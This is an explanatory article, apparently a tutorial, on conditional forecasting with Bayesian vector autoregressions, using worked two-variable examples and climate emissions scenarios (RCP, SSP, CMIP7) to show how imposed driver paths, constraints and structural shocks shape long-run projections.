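# Conditional forecasting with vector autoregressions: emissions paths and the limits of long-run results

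## What are a vector autoregression, a driver path and a conditional forecast?

A conditional forecast predicts what is likely to happen to some quantities if another follows a given future path. For example, a central bank may forecast inflation assuming that interest rates stay where they are. A climate researcher may forecast how warm the world will be in 2050 if the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air keeps rising, and how much cooler it will be if CO2 levels off. The quantity whose path the forecaster fixes is called the driver.

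Economists often compute conditional forecasts with a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts several series from their recent past. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Chan, Pettenuzzo, Poon and colleagues, 2024) defines a conditional forecast as a projection of some variables given the future paths of others. An unconditional forecast takes no future path as given, so the model must also forecast the driver.

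In practice, a user can set up a conditional forecast by filling in some cells of a table. The software manual *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) gives an example for the Polish labour market. The user supplies a table with one row for each of the next three years and one column for each variable, enters future values of gross domestic product (GDP), and leaves the other cells blank. The software takes the GDP values as given and forecasts the blank cells. The climate applications do much the same with greenhouse gases in place of GDP, but over decades.

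### The model

A VAR has one equation per variable, and all the equations have the same form. This period's value equals a constant, plus a weighted sum of recent values of every variable, plus an error. With the variables stacked in a list y(t), the whole system fits on one line:

y(t) = c + Φ₁ y(t−1) + Φ₂ y(t−2) + … + Φ_P y(t−P) + u(t)

Here c is a list of constants and each Φ is a square table of weights. The entry in row i and column j of Φ₁ is how much one extra unit of variable j last period adds to the forecast of variable i. The earlier values are called lags, and P is the number of lags in the model.

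*Arctic Amplification of Anthropogenic Forcing* (Goulet Coulombe and Göbel, 2021) uses a model of this kind for the Arctic. The model has eight monthly series from 1980 through 2018: CO2, cloud cover, precipitation, air temperature, sea surface temperature, sea ice extent, sea ice thickness, and albedo (the share of sunlight that the surface reflects). It has twelve lags, so each month's forecast of ice extent uses the previous twelve months of all eight series. *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?* (Phella, Gabriel and Martins, 2025) applies the method to global temperature, with eight annual series from 1850 to 2023 and four lags.

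The last term, u(t), holds the forecast errors, the part of each variable that the equations did not predict. These errors average zero over time, but errors in the same period are usually correlated across variables. For example, a month with warmer air than the model predicted may also have less ice than predicted. A forecast error is therefore not a separate cause. Splitting the errors into structural shocks, which can be interpreted causally, requires assumptions that an unconditional forecast does not need.

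To forecast, the forecaster puts the latest P observations into the right-hand side of the equations, sets the coming error to its average of zero, and calculates the next period's values. The forecaster then treats those values as data to calculate the period after that, and so on. The Arctic model takes about 500 of these steps to get from the end of 2018 to September 2060. To get a range, the forecaster draws random errors at each step, repeats the whole run many times, and reports the band that contains, say, 90% of the simulated futures.

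### A two-variable example

A very small VAR is enough to show most of what matters about conditional forecasts. Let x be the driver, for instance the concentration of a greenhouse gas, and let y be the outcome, for instance temperature, both in arbitrary units:

x(t) = x(t−1) + u(t)

y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + 0.1 x(t−1) + v(t)

Both errors have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.25.

The first equation makes x a random walk, so each error shifts it permanently. The outcome y keeps 80% of its previous value and gains 10% of the previous x. If x stays constant, y moves toward the level where y = 0.8y + 0.1x, which is y = 0.5x, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap each period.

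If x starts at 10 and y at 5, the forecast of x for the next period is 10, and the forecast of y is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 + 1 = 5. These equal the starting values, so every later round repeats them, and the unconditional forecast stays at x = 10 and y = 5. If y started at 4 instead, its forecasts would be 4.2, 4.36 and so on, rising towards 5.

The centre of the forecast stays constant, but the uncertainty around it grows. The error in forecasting y has a standard deviation of 1 one period ahead and 1.3 two periods ahead, because the second period's error also includes 0.8 of the first period's error in y and 0.1 of its error in x. For x, the standard deviations are 1 and about 1.41.

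Because of the covariance of 0.25, when x is one unit above its forecast, y is on average 0.25 above its own, even though neither equation contains a same-period effect of x on y. The model does not show whether x affects y within the period, y affects x, or something outside the model affects both. Neither the covariance nor its cause affects the unconditional forecast, but both matter when someone imposes a value of x that differs from the forecast of 10.

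### Why hundreds of coefficients need a prior

Each of the Arctic model's eight equations has 97 coefficients (eight variables times twelve lags, plus a constant), for a total of 776. The record covers 468 months, the first twelve of which serve only as lags. The global temperature model has 33 coefficients per equation and 170 usable years. Both records consist largely of smooth trends, so neighbouring observations carry much of the same information and provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

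Ordinary least squares would choose the weights that best fit the past. With so many weights to adjust, it would partly fit chance patterns in the data, and weights fitted to chance patterns distort the forecast when the forecaster applies them hundreds of times in a row.

Bayesian estimation deals with this by combining the data with a prior, a probability distribution for the weights chosen before seeing the data. A weight can move far from its prior value if the data contain enough information about it, but otherwise stays close. This pull toward the prior is called shrinkage, and it is soft, meaning that it doesn't rule out any weight.

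Goulet Coulombe and Göbel use a common choice, the Minnesota prior, which amounts to a few rules of thumb about time series:

- A variable's own previous value is its best single predictor. The prior centres that weight on a positive number (0.9 in the Arctic model) and every other weight on zero.
- Other variables' lags usually matter less than a variable's own, so their weights get a stronger pull towards zero.
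- Distant lags usually matter less than recent ones, so the pull also grows with the lag.

Another setting controls how tight the prior is overall, and the two authors choose these settings with a data-driven procedure. The two-variable example fits the pattern this prior favours, with own weights of 1 and 0.8 and a cross-weight of only 0.1. Phella and colleagues use a different prior that also shrinks the cross-variable weights separately, and report that their results still hold with a Minnesota-type prior.

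Estimation then gives a distribution of plausible weights rather than a single best set. Forecasters draw many sets of weights from this distribution and simulate a forecast with each, so the forecast bands reflect uncertainty about the weights as well as random future errors.

### Forecasts, scenarios and counterfactuals

The terms "forecast", "scenario" and "counterfactual" are often confused, partly because the arithmetic behind them is so similar. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, distinguish them by what they can be compared with, though they grant that the boundary can be fuzzy. A forecast is a statement about what will happen, so it can be scored against what does happen. A scenario concerns what should happen if certain assumed conditions come about. A counterfactual concerns an outcome that can no longer happen because something else already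 has.

In VAR work, a scenario is an assumed path of the driver, with no probability attached. For example, x might jump to 11 next period and stay there. The conditional forecast is the model's forecast of y given that path, and the scenario difference is the gap between the forecasts of y under two such paths. An example of a counterfactual is where y would be now if x had been 8 for the past five periods instead of its actual value of 10.

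Climate scientists call a conditional forecast a projection. *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions that may or may not come true. Another IPCC glossary, *AR6 SYR Annex I*, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". This dependence on assumptions makes conditional forecasts hard to test, because if the driver does not follow the assumed path, an error in the forecast outcome is not evidence against the model and an accurate forecast is only weak evidence for it.

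Applied papers use the terms more loosely. Phella and colleagues reserve the name "counterfactual" for one exercise, in which a low-emissions path begins in 2016 although their data run to 2023. That fits the strict sense, since the first eight years of the path replace what actually happened. But their abstract also uses "counterfactual scenario analysis" for paths that lie wholly in the future, which are plain scenarios.

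### Emissions, concentrations and forcing

Emissions are a flow, the amount of a gas that enters the air each year, usually measured in billions of tonnes for CO2. The concentration is a stock, the amount in the air at a given time, measured in parts per million (ppm) for CO2 and parts per billion for methane. Radiative forcing is the effect on the Earth's energy balance of a change in an external driver, such as the CO2 concentration or the output of the sun. The IPCC defines it as the resulting change in downward minus upward radiation, in watts per square metre.

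The stock of CO2 in the air responds slowly to the flow of emissions. According to the same IPCC glossary, 15 to 40% of a pulse of emitted CO2 stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. Emissions can therefore fall for years while the concentration keeps rising. A flat concentration path represents emissions low enough to match what the oceans and the land take up, not constant emissions.

Both climate papers use the word "emissions" for series that measure concentrations. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel refer to CO2 emissions throughout, but their data appendix lists a global monthly mean of CO2 from the US agency NOAA. Phella and colleagues label two of their variables "Carbon dioxide emissions" and "Methane emissions" but give the units as parts per million and parts per billion.

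The difference between CO2 emissions and CO2 concentration matters. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel give the fall in emissions during the 2020 pandemic as an example of a CO2 shock, but one year's dip in emissions barely changes the total amount of CO2 in the atmosphere. The models also start from the concentration, so a reader who takes the word "emissions" literally will wrongly think that they trace the whole chain from emissions to sea ice. How quickly a cut in emissions would change the concentration path has to be worked out separately, before the VAR is used.

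### Where the standard paths come from

Both papers take their driver paths from sets that the climate research community maintains so that different groups can work from the same assumptions. The paths start as output from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and land use with a simplified climate. Several research teams run these models. Climate modellers then use the output in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), a coordinated round of simulations every six to seven years that the IPCC uses in its assessments.

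The representative concentration pathways (RCPs) are four such paths, named for their approximate radiative forcing in 2100. Under RCP2.6, forcing peaks near 3 watts per square metre and then declines to 2.6. RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 level off at about the values in their names, and RCP8.5 is the highest of the four. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel use RCP2.6, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5.

The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) came next. SSP1 to SSP5 are five storylines about population, growth and technology. A longer label such as SSP5-8.5 refers to a greenhouse gas path. This one is based on the fifth storyline and reaches a forcing of about 8.5 in 2100. Phella and colleagues take their high paths from SSP4-6.0 and SSP5-8.5 and their low paths from SSP1-1.9 and SSP1-2.6.

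Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, have since set out seven new scenarios for the seventh round of CMIP, with plainer names that run from Very Low to High. They assign the scenarios no probabilities and require only that each be plausible. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the team released the underlying emissions data on 1 September 2026. By 16 November, modelling groups had produced enough output for a seminar, EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), on results they had submitted to the project's data portal or were about to submit. New simulations in late 2026 therefore use the CMIP7 set, while the IPCC's most recent assessment and most published work still use the SSPs.

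The biggest change is at the top of the range. Hausfather ran the highest path of each generation through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario set | Model round | IPCC assessment | Highest path | Median warming in 2100 above 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRES | CMIP3 | Fourth | A1FI | 4.6°C |
| RCP | CMIP5 | Fifth | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C |
| SSP | CMIP6 | Sixth | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C |
| CMIP7 | CMIP7 | Seventh (under way) | High | 3.3°C |

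Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. Severe warming remains possible on the new High path because the climate's response to emissions is uncertain. The World Climate Research Programme, which runs CMIP, notes in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. The low end of the range has shifted too, because SSP1-1.9 assumed that global emissions would start to fall rapidly in 2020, and they did not.

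A conditional forecast is still a correct answer to an "if" question even when the path it assumes is implausible. But the label "business as usual", which Phella and colleagues give to their high-emissions case, is no longer accurate. The closest match in the new set is the Medium scenario, which extends the policies of 2025 and reaches 2.9°C in 2100 by Hausfather's calculation. Its designers decline to call even that scenario the most likely.

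In earlier CMIP rounds, every climate model received the same CO2 concentrations. In CMIP7, models with a carbon cycle will mostly receive CO2 emissions and calculate the concentration themselves, so one scenario leads to a range of concentrations. A VAR with CO2 in parts per million needs a single path or an explicit range. The scenario designers supply a median concentration path for each scenario, meant for climate models without a carbon cycle, but a forecaster who uses it leaves out the uncertainty about how much of the emitted CO2 stays in the air.

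## How is a future path imposed on the model?

The simplest way to impose a driver path is to replace the driver's own equation with the assumed values and run the other equations forward as usual. This treats the driver as exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model affects it. The alternative is conditioning, in which the forecaster keeps the driver's equation, considers only the possible futures where the driver follows the assumed path, and averages the other variables over them.

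The two methods can give different forecasts even with the same coefficients and the same path. The two-variable example shows why. In it, x is a random walk with error u, and y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + 0.1 x(t−1) + v(t). The errors each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.25. The unconditional forecast stays at x = 10 and y = 5, but the imposed path has x fall to 8 next period and stay there.

If x is an outside input, y does not move at first, because it depends on the previous period's x, which was still 10. The forecast is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5. One period later it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.8, and then 4.64.

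Conditioning on x = 8 immediately lowers the forecast of y. The forecast of x was 10, so a value of 8 means that the error u was −2. Because the errors covary, v then averages 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5, and the forecast of y falls from 5 to 4.5. After that, x stays at 8, the value its equation gives, so u is zero and v averages zero. The next two forecasts of y are 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4 and 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.32.

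| Period | Assumed x | y with x as an outside input | y by conditioning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.64 | 4.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 8 | 4.13 | 4.07 | 0.07 |
| Long run | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Both forecasts approach 4, the level at which y settles when x is 8, and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth each period. But it shrinks only because x departs from its equation's prediction just once, at the cut. If x instead fell by 1 every period, each fall would be a new error of −1. Under conditioning, each error would lower y by another 0.25, and the gap between the methods would grow towards 1.25. Emissions scenarios tend to move away from past trends over decades, so the choice of method can still matter at long horizons.

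### Stacking the future into one list

A forecast of eight variables over decades needs a general formula, and stepping forward one period at a time does not always work. Doan, Litterman and Sims (1983), in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, explained that this method can fail because a condition on a later value of one variable carries information about earlier values of all the others. For example, if slow money growth tends to come 12 to 18 months after an unexpected rise in interest rates, someone who knows that money will grow slowly next year should expect interest rates to rise soon.

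The solution is to handle all periods at once. Put every future value of every variable into one long list, Y. For two periods of the example, Y = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂). If the errors are Gaussian (normally distributed), then so is Y, because the model is linear. Its mean m is the unconditional forecast, here (10, 5, 10, 5). Its covariance matrix V records how forecast errors at different dates and in different variables move together:

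| | x₁ | y₁ | x₂ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3 |
| y₁ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.825 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.55 |
| y₂ | 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.55 | 1.69 |

For instance, the 0.3 that links x₁ with y₂ is 0.1 from the direct effect of x₁ on y₂, plus 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 from the part of y₁ that moves with x₁ and persists.

The driver path becomes a set of linear restrictions, R Y = r. In the simplest case, each row of R contains a single 1, which picks out one future value in Y, and r lists the assumed values. A row can also average several future values. Doan and colleagues used averages to analyse a December 1982 forecast by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO). They fixed average growth, inflation and interest rates for 1983 and 1984 and used the model to compute the monthly values.

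The rest is a regression. Split Y into a part that the restricted values R Y predict and a remainder e:

Y = m + K (R Y − R m) + e

Choose K so that e is uncorrelated with R Y. This requires V R′ − K R V R′ = 0, where the prime marks a transposed matrix, and so

K = V R′ (R V R′)⁻¹

For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so fixing R Y at r does not change the distribution of e. The conditional forecast therefore has

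mean: m + K (r − R m)

covariance: V − K R V

The mean is the unconditional forecast plus a correction proportional to the gap between the assumed path and the model's own forecast of the driver. The covariance is smaller than V because fixing the path removes some uncertainty.

In the example, r − R m is (−2, −2). The rows of K are (0.25, 0) for y₁ and (0.05, 0.25) for y₂. So y₁ changes by 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5, and y₂ changes by 0.05 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.6. The forecasts are 4.5 and 4.4, as before.

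The formula also covers cases that the step-by-step method cannot. If the forecaster fixes only x₂ at 8 and leaves x₁ free, the conditional forecast of x₁ is 9, because the most likely way for x to fall by two units over two periods is to fall by one unit in each. The forecast of y₁ falls to 4.75 and that of y₂ to 4.45, so the condition on the second period changes the forecasts for the first.

### The smallest shocks that deliver the path

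Doan and colleagues reached this solution by thinking about errors instead of outcomes. Rescale the future errors so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and call the resulting list of shocks ε. These shocks need no causal interpretation. Every future is then m + Bε, where B holds the effect of each shock on each later value, and V = B B′. The driver path requires

R B ε = r − R m

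There are as many shocks as future values but far fewer restrictions, so infinitely many combinations of shocks produce the same path. Doan and colleagues chose the one with the smallest sum of squares:

ε* = (R B)′ (R V R′)⁻¹ (r − R m)

Adding B ε* to m gives the conditional mean above. The shocks with the smallest sum of squares are also the most probable, because the Gaussian density falls as that sum rises.

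This explains why conditioning moves y at once when x falls. Errors of −2 in x and −0.5 in y are a smaller intervention than errors of −2 and 0, because after rescaling their sum of squares is exactly 4 rather than 4.27. Errors in x and y usually share a sign, so a fall in x alone is slightly less likely than a fall in both.

Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, proved that the least-squares path equals the conditional mean. They also supplied the covariance, which earlier work had left out. Until then, economists had published conditional forecasts as single lines without error bands. Doan and colleagues had assumed that the series are stationary, meaning that they fluctuate around stable averages. Waggoner and Zha's proof does not need this assumption, which matters for climate work because neither CO2 nor temperature has been stationary over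 the period of the data.

Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, describe the same solution in terms of distributions. Of all the distributions of future shocks that satisfy the restrictions, it is the closest to the unconditional distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The size of the shocks also shows how unusual a path is. Doan and colleagues called the square root of the sum of the squared shocks an "implausibility index" and read it like a number of standard deviations. The CBO had projected slower growth and lower inflation and interest rates than the model did, and the index was between 3.0 and 4.4, depending on how they estimated the covariance of the forecast errors. As a check, they simulated 200 futures from the model, and only four had growth as low as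 the CBO's in both years. For the cut in x from 10 to 8, the index is 2, and the chance of a fall at least that large in one period is about 2%. Because the squared shocks add up over time, a path on which x falls by 1 in each of 50 periods has an index of about 7, although no single step is unusual.

Small shocks in this sense are the most likely ones according to past correlations. A policy that cuts emissions might work through quite different shocks, and attributing the path to specific shocks requires causal assumptions that the formula does not include.

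### When the two methods agree

Conditioning and the outside input give the same mean forecast if the outcome does not feed back into the driver and the driver's errors are uncorrelated with those of the other variables. The driver path then determines the errors in the driver's equation but gives no information about the other errors, which keep their average of zero. In the example, the first condition already holds because y does not appear in the equation for x. If the covariance were also zero, the conditional forecasts would be 5, 4.8 and 4.64.

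Feedback from y to x can make the two methods' forecasts differ even when the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose that x now rises by 0.5 for each unit by which y exceeded 5 in the period before, and that the forecaster assumes x will be 10 next period and 8 in the period after. Treating x as an outside input still gives a y₁ of 5. Conditioning gives 4.2, because a low y₁ would help to bring x down in period 2, so a fall in x makes a low y₁ more likely. In the most probable combination of errors, the lower y₁ accounts for 0.4 of the two-unit fall in x (0.5 × 0.8), and an error in x accounts for the other 1.6.

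That result correctly describes what usually accompanies a fall in x, but not the effect of a deliberate cut, because a government that reduces x in period 2 does not thereby lower y in period 1. With correlated errors, conditioning also describes what usually accompanies the fall, but whether it gives the effect of a deliberate cut depends on why the errors are correlated. If x affects y within the period, conditioning rightly includes that effect and treating x as an outside input misses it. If y affects x, or something else moves both, a deliberate cut would not bring the extra fall in y.

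Both climate VARs allow feedback and correlated errors, so neither condition holds automatically. Errors have less time to become correlated in monthly data than in annual data, because the lags capture more of the interaction between variables. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* mentions the outside-input method only in a footnote, and advises that it is often better to keep the driver inside the system. That advice is sound for estimating how the variables move together, but it does not settle which method to use for a hypothetical path.

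### Exact values, distributions and ranges

A hard constraint fixes a future value exactly, as in all the examples so far. It suits standard scenarios, which come as one number per year.

A soft constraint gives the restricted values a distribution, with mean r and covariance Ω. The mean forecast stays the same and the covariance gains an extra term:

covariance: V − K R V + K Ω K′

Setting Ω to zero gives the hard constraint. Setting it to R V R′ restores all of V, so the forecast's centre moves but its spread doesn't change. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer imposed the same oil price targets both ways and confirmed that the means are the same for any given set of coefficients. A reader who sees only the central line of a scenario therefore cannot tell which kind of constraint was used.

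"x will be about 8" can mean two things. The formula above replaces the model's forecast of x with the forecaster's distribution, so if that distribution has mean 8 and variance 1, x₁ averages 8 and y₁ averages 4.5. The forecaster could instead treat the 8 as a noisy measurement and combine it with the model's forecast of 10, which also has variance 1. Then x₁ averages 9 and y₁ averages 4.75. Combining makes sense when the 8 is information about what will happen, but in a scenario it pulls the assumed path back towards the forecast that the scenario was meant to depart from.

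An inequality constraint keeps a value within a range, such as a central bank's interest rate between 1% and 2% for two years. (Waggoner and Zha call these conditions "soft", a word other papers use differently.) Chan and his co-authors recommend ranges where a forecaster cannot justify an exact path, or where opinion is split into two camps and a single bell curve would assign most of the probability to middle values that few people expect. Phella and colleagues make a similar argument about greenhouse gases, since nobody knows how far the world will be willing and able to cut emissions.

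A range is no more neutral than a single path. Although a scenario has no probability attached, the model assigns its own probabilities to the values within the range, which pulls the average towards the unconditional forecast. If x₁ must lie between 7.5 and 8.5, its average is about 8.15 and the forecast of y₁ is 4.54. If x₁ can be anything up to 8, its average is about 7.6, because values far below 8 are improbable. A low-emissions range that lies well below the model's own forecast will therefore mostly produce futures near its upper edge.

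### Why long horizons were slow

The formulas are short but involve large matrices. Doan and colleagues had ten variables and a horizon of 48 months, which meant a 480 × 480 covariance matrix. They judged this too big to work with and used only eleven selected months. Waggoner and Zha had six variables over 48 months, so their program had to decompose a 288 × 288 matrix at every step of a simulation. One set of forecasts took about 13 hours on a 1990s desktop computer.

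For a matrix without special structure, computing time grows with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling either the horizon or the number of variables makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Forecasters also have to repeat it for thousands of draws of the coefficients. A model the size of the Arctic one, with eight variables over 501 months, has 4,008 future values and a covariance matrix with about 16 million entries.

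Imposing a range was harder still. Waggoner and Zha's method simulates unrestricted futures and discards those that leave the range. In their example, which restricted the US federal funds rate to within two percentage points of a given path, the method kept about 60,000 of 400,000 simulated futures. It quickly becomes impractical with narrow ranges and long horizons. In the two-variable example, about 6% of simulated futures have x between 7.5 and 8.5 in the first period, and only a little over a third of those within the range in any period are still within it in the next. Fewer than one in a billion would stay within the range for 20 periods.

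Chan and his co-authors speed up the calculation by working with the inverse of the covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix. They write the whole future as

H Y = c + ε

where c collects the constants and the effects of past data, and H holds the VAR coefficients. Each period depends directly on only the previous P periods, so the non-zero entries of H lie in a band near its diagonal. The covariance matrix V is usually full of non-zero numbers, because every future value is correlated with almost every other. Its inverse, Q = H′H, is banded like H. For a model of the Arctic one's size, at most about 5% of the entries of Q are non-zero, and a program can skip the rest.

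Conditioning is also easier with Q. Following an idea that they credit to Bańbura, Giannone and Lenza, the four authors treat the driver path as observed data and all other future values as missing. To find the precision matrix of the missing values, it is enough to delete the rows and columns of Q that belong to the driver. If f marks the free values and d the driver's, the conditional mean of the free values is

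m_f − Q_ff⁻¹ Q_fd (r − m_d)

This is equivalent to the earlier formula but doesn't require building V. When the restrictions are ranges, the algorithm first draws the restricted values using a method by Botev that shifts the simulation so that most draws land inside the range. It then fills in the free values as before.

In simulations, the new method gave the same forecasts as older ones and was much faster. With 40 variables, 30 periods and hard constraints on five variables, it took 291 seconds, against 1,873 for an improved version of Waggoner and Zha's algorithm. With eight variables, 20 periods and one variable confined to a range, it took about one minute, against 2,542 minutes. (The paper's introduction gives 80 and 459 minutes for the slow method in a small model, so the exact ratio is uncertain.) A competing method by Andersson, Palmqvist and Waggoner took 70 seconds in the same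 test, but became slower than the new method as the number of ranges grew.

A later algorithm by Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer also reduces computing time. It draws unrestricted future shocks, measures how far the resulting path misses the target, and adds the smallest correction that closes the gap. Its running time depends mainly on the number of restrictions. In large systems with few restrictions, it ran up to twenty times faster than the method of Chan and his co-authors, but it was slower when the restrictions covered 80% of future values.

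But their tests stopped at 24 periods. Fixing one driver throughout the path adds one restriction per period, so computation grows roughly with the cube of the horizon in the newer algorithm but only linearly in the banded method. For a path of 500 months, the banded method may well be the better choice.

### Should an imposed path change the coefficients?

So far the coefficients have come from past data alone, and the driver path has affected only the forecasts. Waggoner and Zha argued that this is wrong as a matter of probability. If the driver really does follow the path, then coefficients that made the path likely deserve more weight than coefficients that made it nearly impossible. Their sampler takes this into account by alternating between two steps:

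1. Given a set of coefficients, draw a complete future in which the driver follows the path.
2. Add that future to the data set as if it had been observed, and draw new coefficients from the extended data.

After many rounds, the draws reflect both the historical data and the condition.

Waggoner and Zha tested the method on US data ending in December 1980, forecasting the next four years given the interest rates that the Federal Reserve later set. With the coefficients fixed at their best-fitting values and no informative prior, the model predicted a far worse recession in 1982 than the one that occurred, and most outcomes fell outside its narrow bands. With the sampler, most outcomes fell inside or close to the 68% bands. This is good evidence for accounting for uncertainty about the coefficients, but much weaker evidence for learning about them from the path, because the sampler does both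 and Waggoner and Zha did not test them separately. The difference between fixed and sampled coefficients was also much smaller when they used an informative prior.

The path in that test consisted of the actual interest rates of 1981 to 1984, so it contained information about how the economy worked. The same is true of missing values in historical records. The software in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* estimates these values together with the coefficients, which is reasonable because they existed and the surrounding data contain information about them.

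A hypothetical path is different because nobody has observed it. Suppose that x rose by an average of 1 per period over 100 periods of data, and that a scenario holds it flat for the next 50. If the forecaster adds the scenario to the data, the estimated trend drops from 1 to 0.67. Adding a scenario in which x rises by 2 per period instead raises the estimate to 1.33. The forecaster would then have two models of the same history, and the gap between their forecasts would reflect different coefficients as well as different driver paths, whereas a scenario difference compares one model under two paths.

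The problem is worst for long scenarios and short records. The Arctic data cover 468 months, and a path to September 2060 would add 501 hypothetical months. The problem is smaller for the global temperature model, which has 174 years of data and a path of 27 years.

Most researchers estimate the coefficients first and impose the path afterwards. Chan and his co-authors do so too, though they concede that "proper Bayesian inference" would take the conditions into account when drawing the coefficients. This concession seems unnecessary for scenarios, because researchers usually use scenarios to work out what the relationships estimated from past data would imply if CO2 followed a given path, and the two-step method does that. Waggoner and Zha's sampler, which takes the conditions into account, is the right tool for estimating what to expect if we learn that CO2 will follow the path.

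A weakness of the two-step method is that it treats every path alike. If a path is almost impossible under the estimated model, there is reason to doubt the forecast, but a reader can't tell this from the forecast alone. *Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy* (Chernis, Koop and colleagues, 2024) weights candidate interest rate paths by their probability under the model before assessing their consequences, so large departures count for less. This helps a central bank choose among policies. A climate researcher studying a sharp break with past emissions can't simply give the break a low weight, but can report the implausibility index of Doan and colleagues next to the forecast.

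## Which shocks produce the imposed path, and why does it matter?

A driver can follow the same path for different reasons, and each reason implies a different forecast for the other variables. For example, the same rise in the oil price may come from a war that cuts supply and slows growth, or from a booming economy that uses more oil. An ordinary conditional forecast mixes such causes, giving most weight to those that have moved the driver most in the past.

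To separate the causes, a forecaster needs to identify the structural shocks behind the forecast errors. These shocks are uncorrelated with each other, unlike the errors. The data show how the errors are correlated, but not how the shocks combine to produce them.

### One cut, several possible causes

In the two-variable example, x falls from 10 to 8 and stays there. The errors in x and y each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.25. Suppose that there are two structural shocks, one to the driver and one to the outcome, each with variance 1. At least two causal accounts fit the covariance equally well:

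- Driver shocks affect the outcome within the period. A driver shock of 1 raises x by 1 and y by 0.25, and an outcome shock moves only y.
- Outcome shocks affect the driver within the period. An outcome shock of 1 raises y by 1 and x by 0.25, and a driver shock moves only x.

If driver shocks affect the outcome, a driver shock of −2 produces the cut and immediately lowers y to 4.5. If outcome shocks affect the driver instead, a driver shock of about −2.07 produces the cut and y stays at 5. In this second case, an outcome shock of −8 could also produce the whole cut, but y would fall to −3.

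| What produces the fall in x | y in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Sum of squared shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver shock that also moves y | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.32 | 4 |
| Driver shock that moves only x | 5 | 4.8 | 4.64 | 4.27 |
| Outcome shock that also moves x | −3 | −1.6 | −0.48 | 64 |

Ordinary conditioning gives 4.5 under both accounts. If outcome shocks affect the driver, the most probable way for x to fall by 2 is a driver shock of −1.94 and an outcome shock of −0.5. The forecast of y is then low because a fall in y probably contributed to the fall in x, not because the cut lowered y.

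The difference is easier to see when the covariance is negative. With a covariance of −0.25, an error of −2 in x implies an average error of +0.5 in y. Conditioning therefore raises the forecast of y to 5.5, followed by 5.2 and 4.96, even though x was cut and y must eventually settle at 4. Emissions and temperature could behave like this. A cold winter increases heating, so unexpectedly high emissions tend to coincide with unexpectedly low temperatures. When emissions are unexpectedly low, the winter was probably mild, so the model forecasts a higher temperature. This is reasonable in an ordinary year, but a law that cuts emissions does not make the winter mild. Correlated errors are one possible explanation for the first-year jump in the global temperature model's scenarios.

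The last column of the table gives the smallest sum of squared shocks that can produce the path. This equals s²/p, where s is the error the path requires in the driver, measured in standard deviations, and p is the share of the driver's error variance that comes from the shocks allowed to produce it. When outcome shocks affect the driver, they account for 6.25% of its error variance, so if they must produce the whole cut, the sum is at least 4/0.0625 = 64. Driver shocks account for the other 93.75%, so if they act alone, the sum is at least 4.27. The difference between 4 and 4.27 is no reason to prefer a forecast of 4.5 to one of 5, because the two causal accounts fit the data equally well.

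### When the outcome feeds back on the driver

The choice of shocks also affects the forecast for periods before the driver changes. In the earlier feedback example, x rises by 0.5 for each unit by which y exceeded 5 in the period before. Conditioning on x = 10 in period 1 and x = 8 in period 2 lowered the forecast of y in period 1 to 4.2. That forecast stays at 5 if only driver shocks may produce the path, and falls to 1 if only outcome shocks may produce it.

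For emissions, the feedback could come from heating demand that responds to the previous year's temperature. If a warm year reduces emissions the following year, conditioning on low emissions in 2031 raises the forecast temperature for 2030.

This backward influence disappears when the forecaster fixes the driver in every period and allows only one kind of shock to produce the path, if that shock moves the driver within the same period. Each shock then has to make up whatever difference from the path remains after the earlier shocks, so the forecaster can calculate the shocks one at a time. In the feedback example, driver shocks move x within the same period, but outcome shocks affect it only a period later, so using outcome shocks requires y to fall in advance. If the path leaves some periods unspecified, later values can again affect earlier ones, because the forecaster can spread the required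 shocks over several periods.

### Structural scenarios

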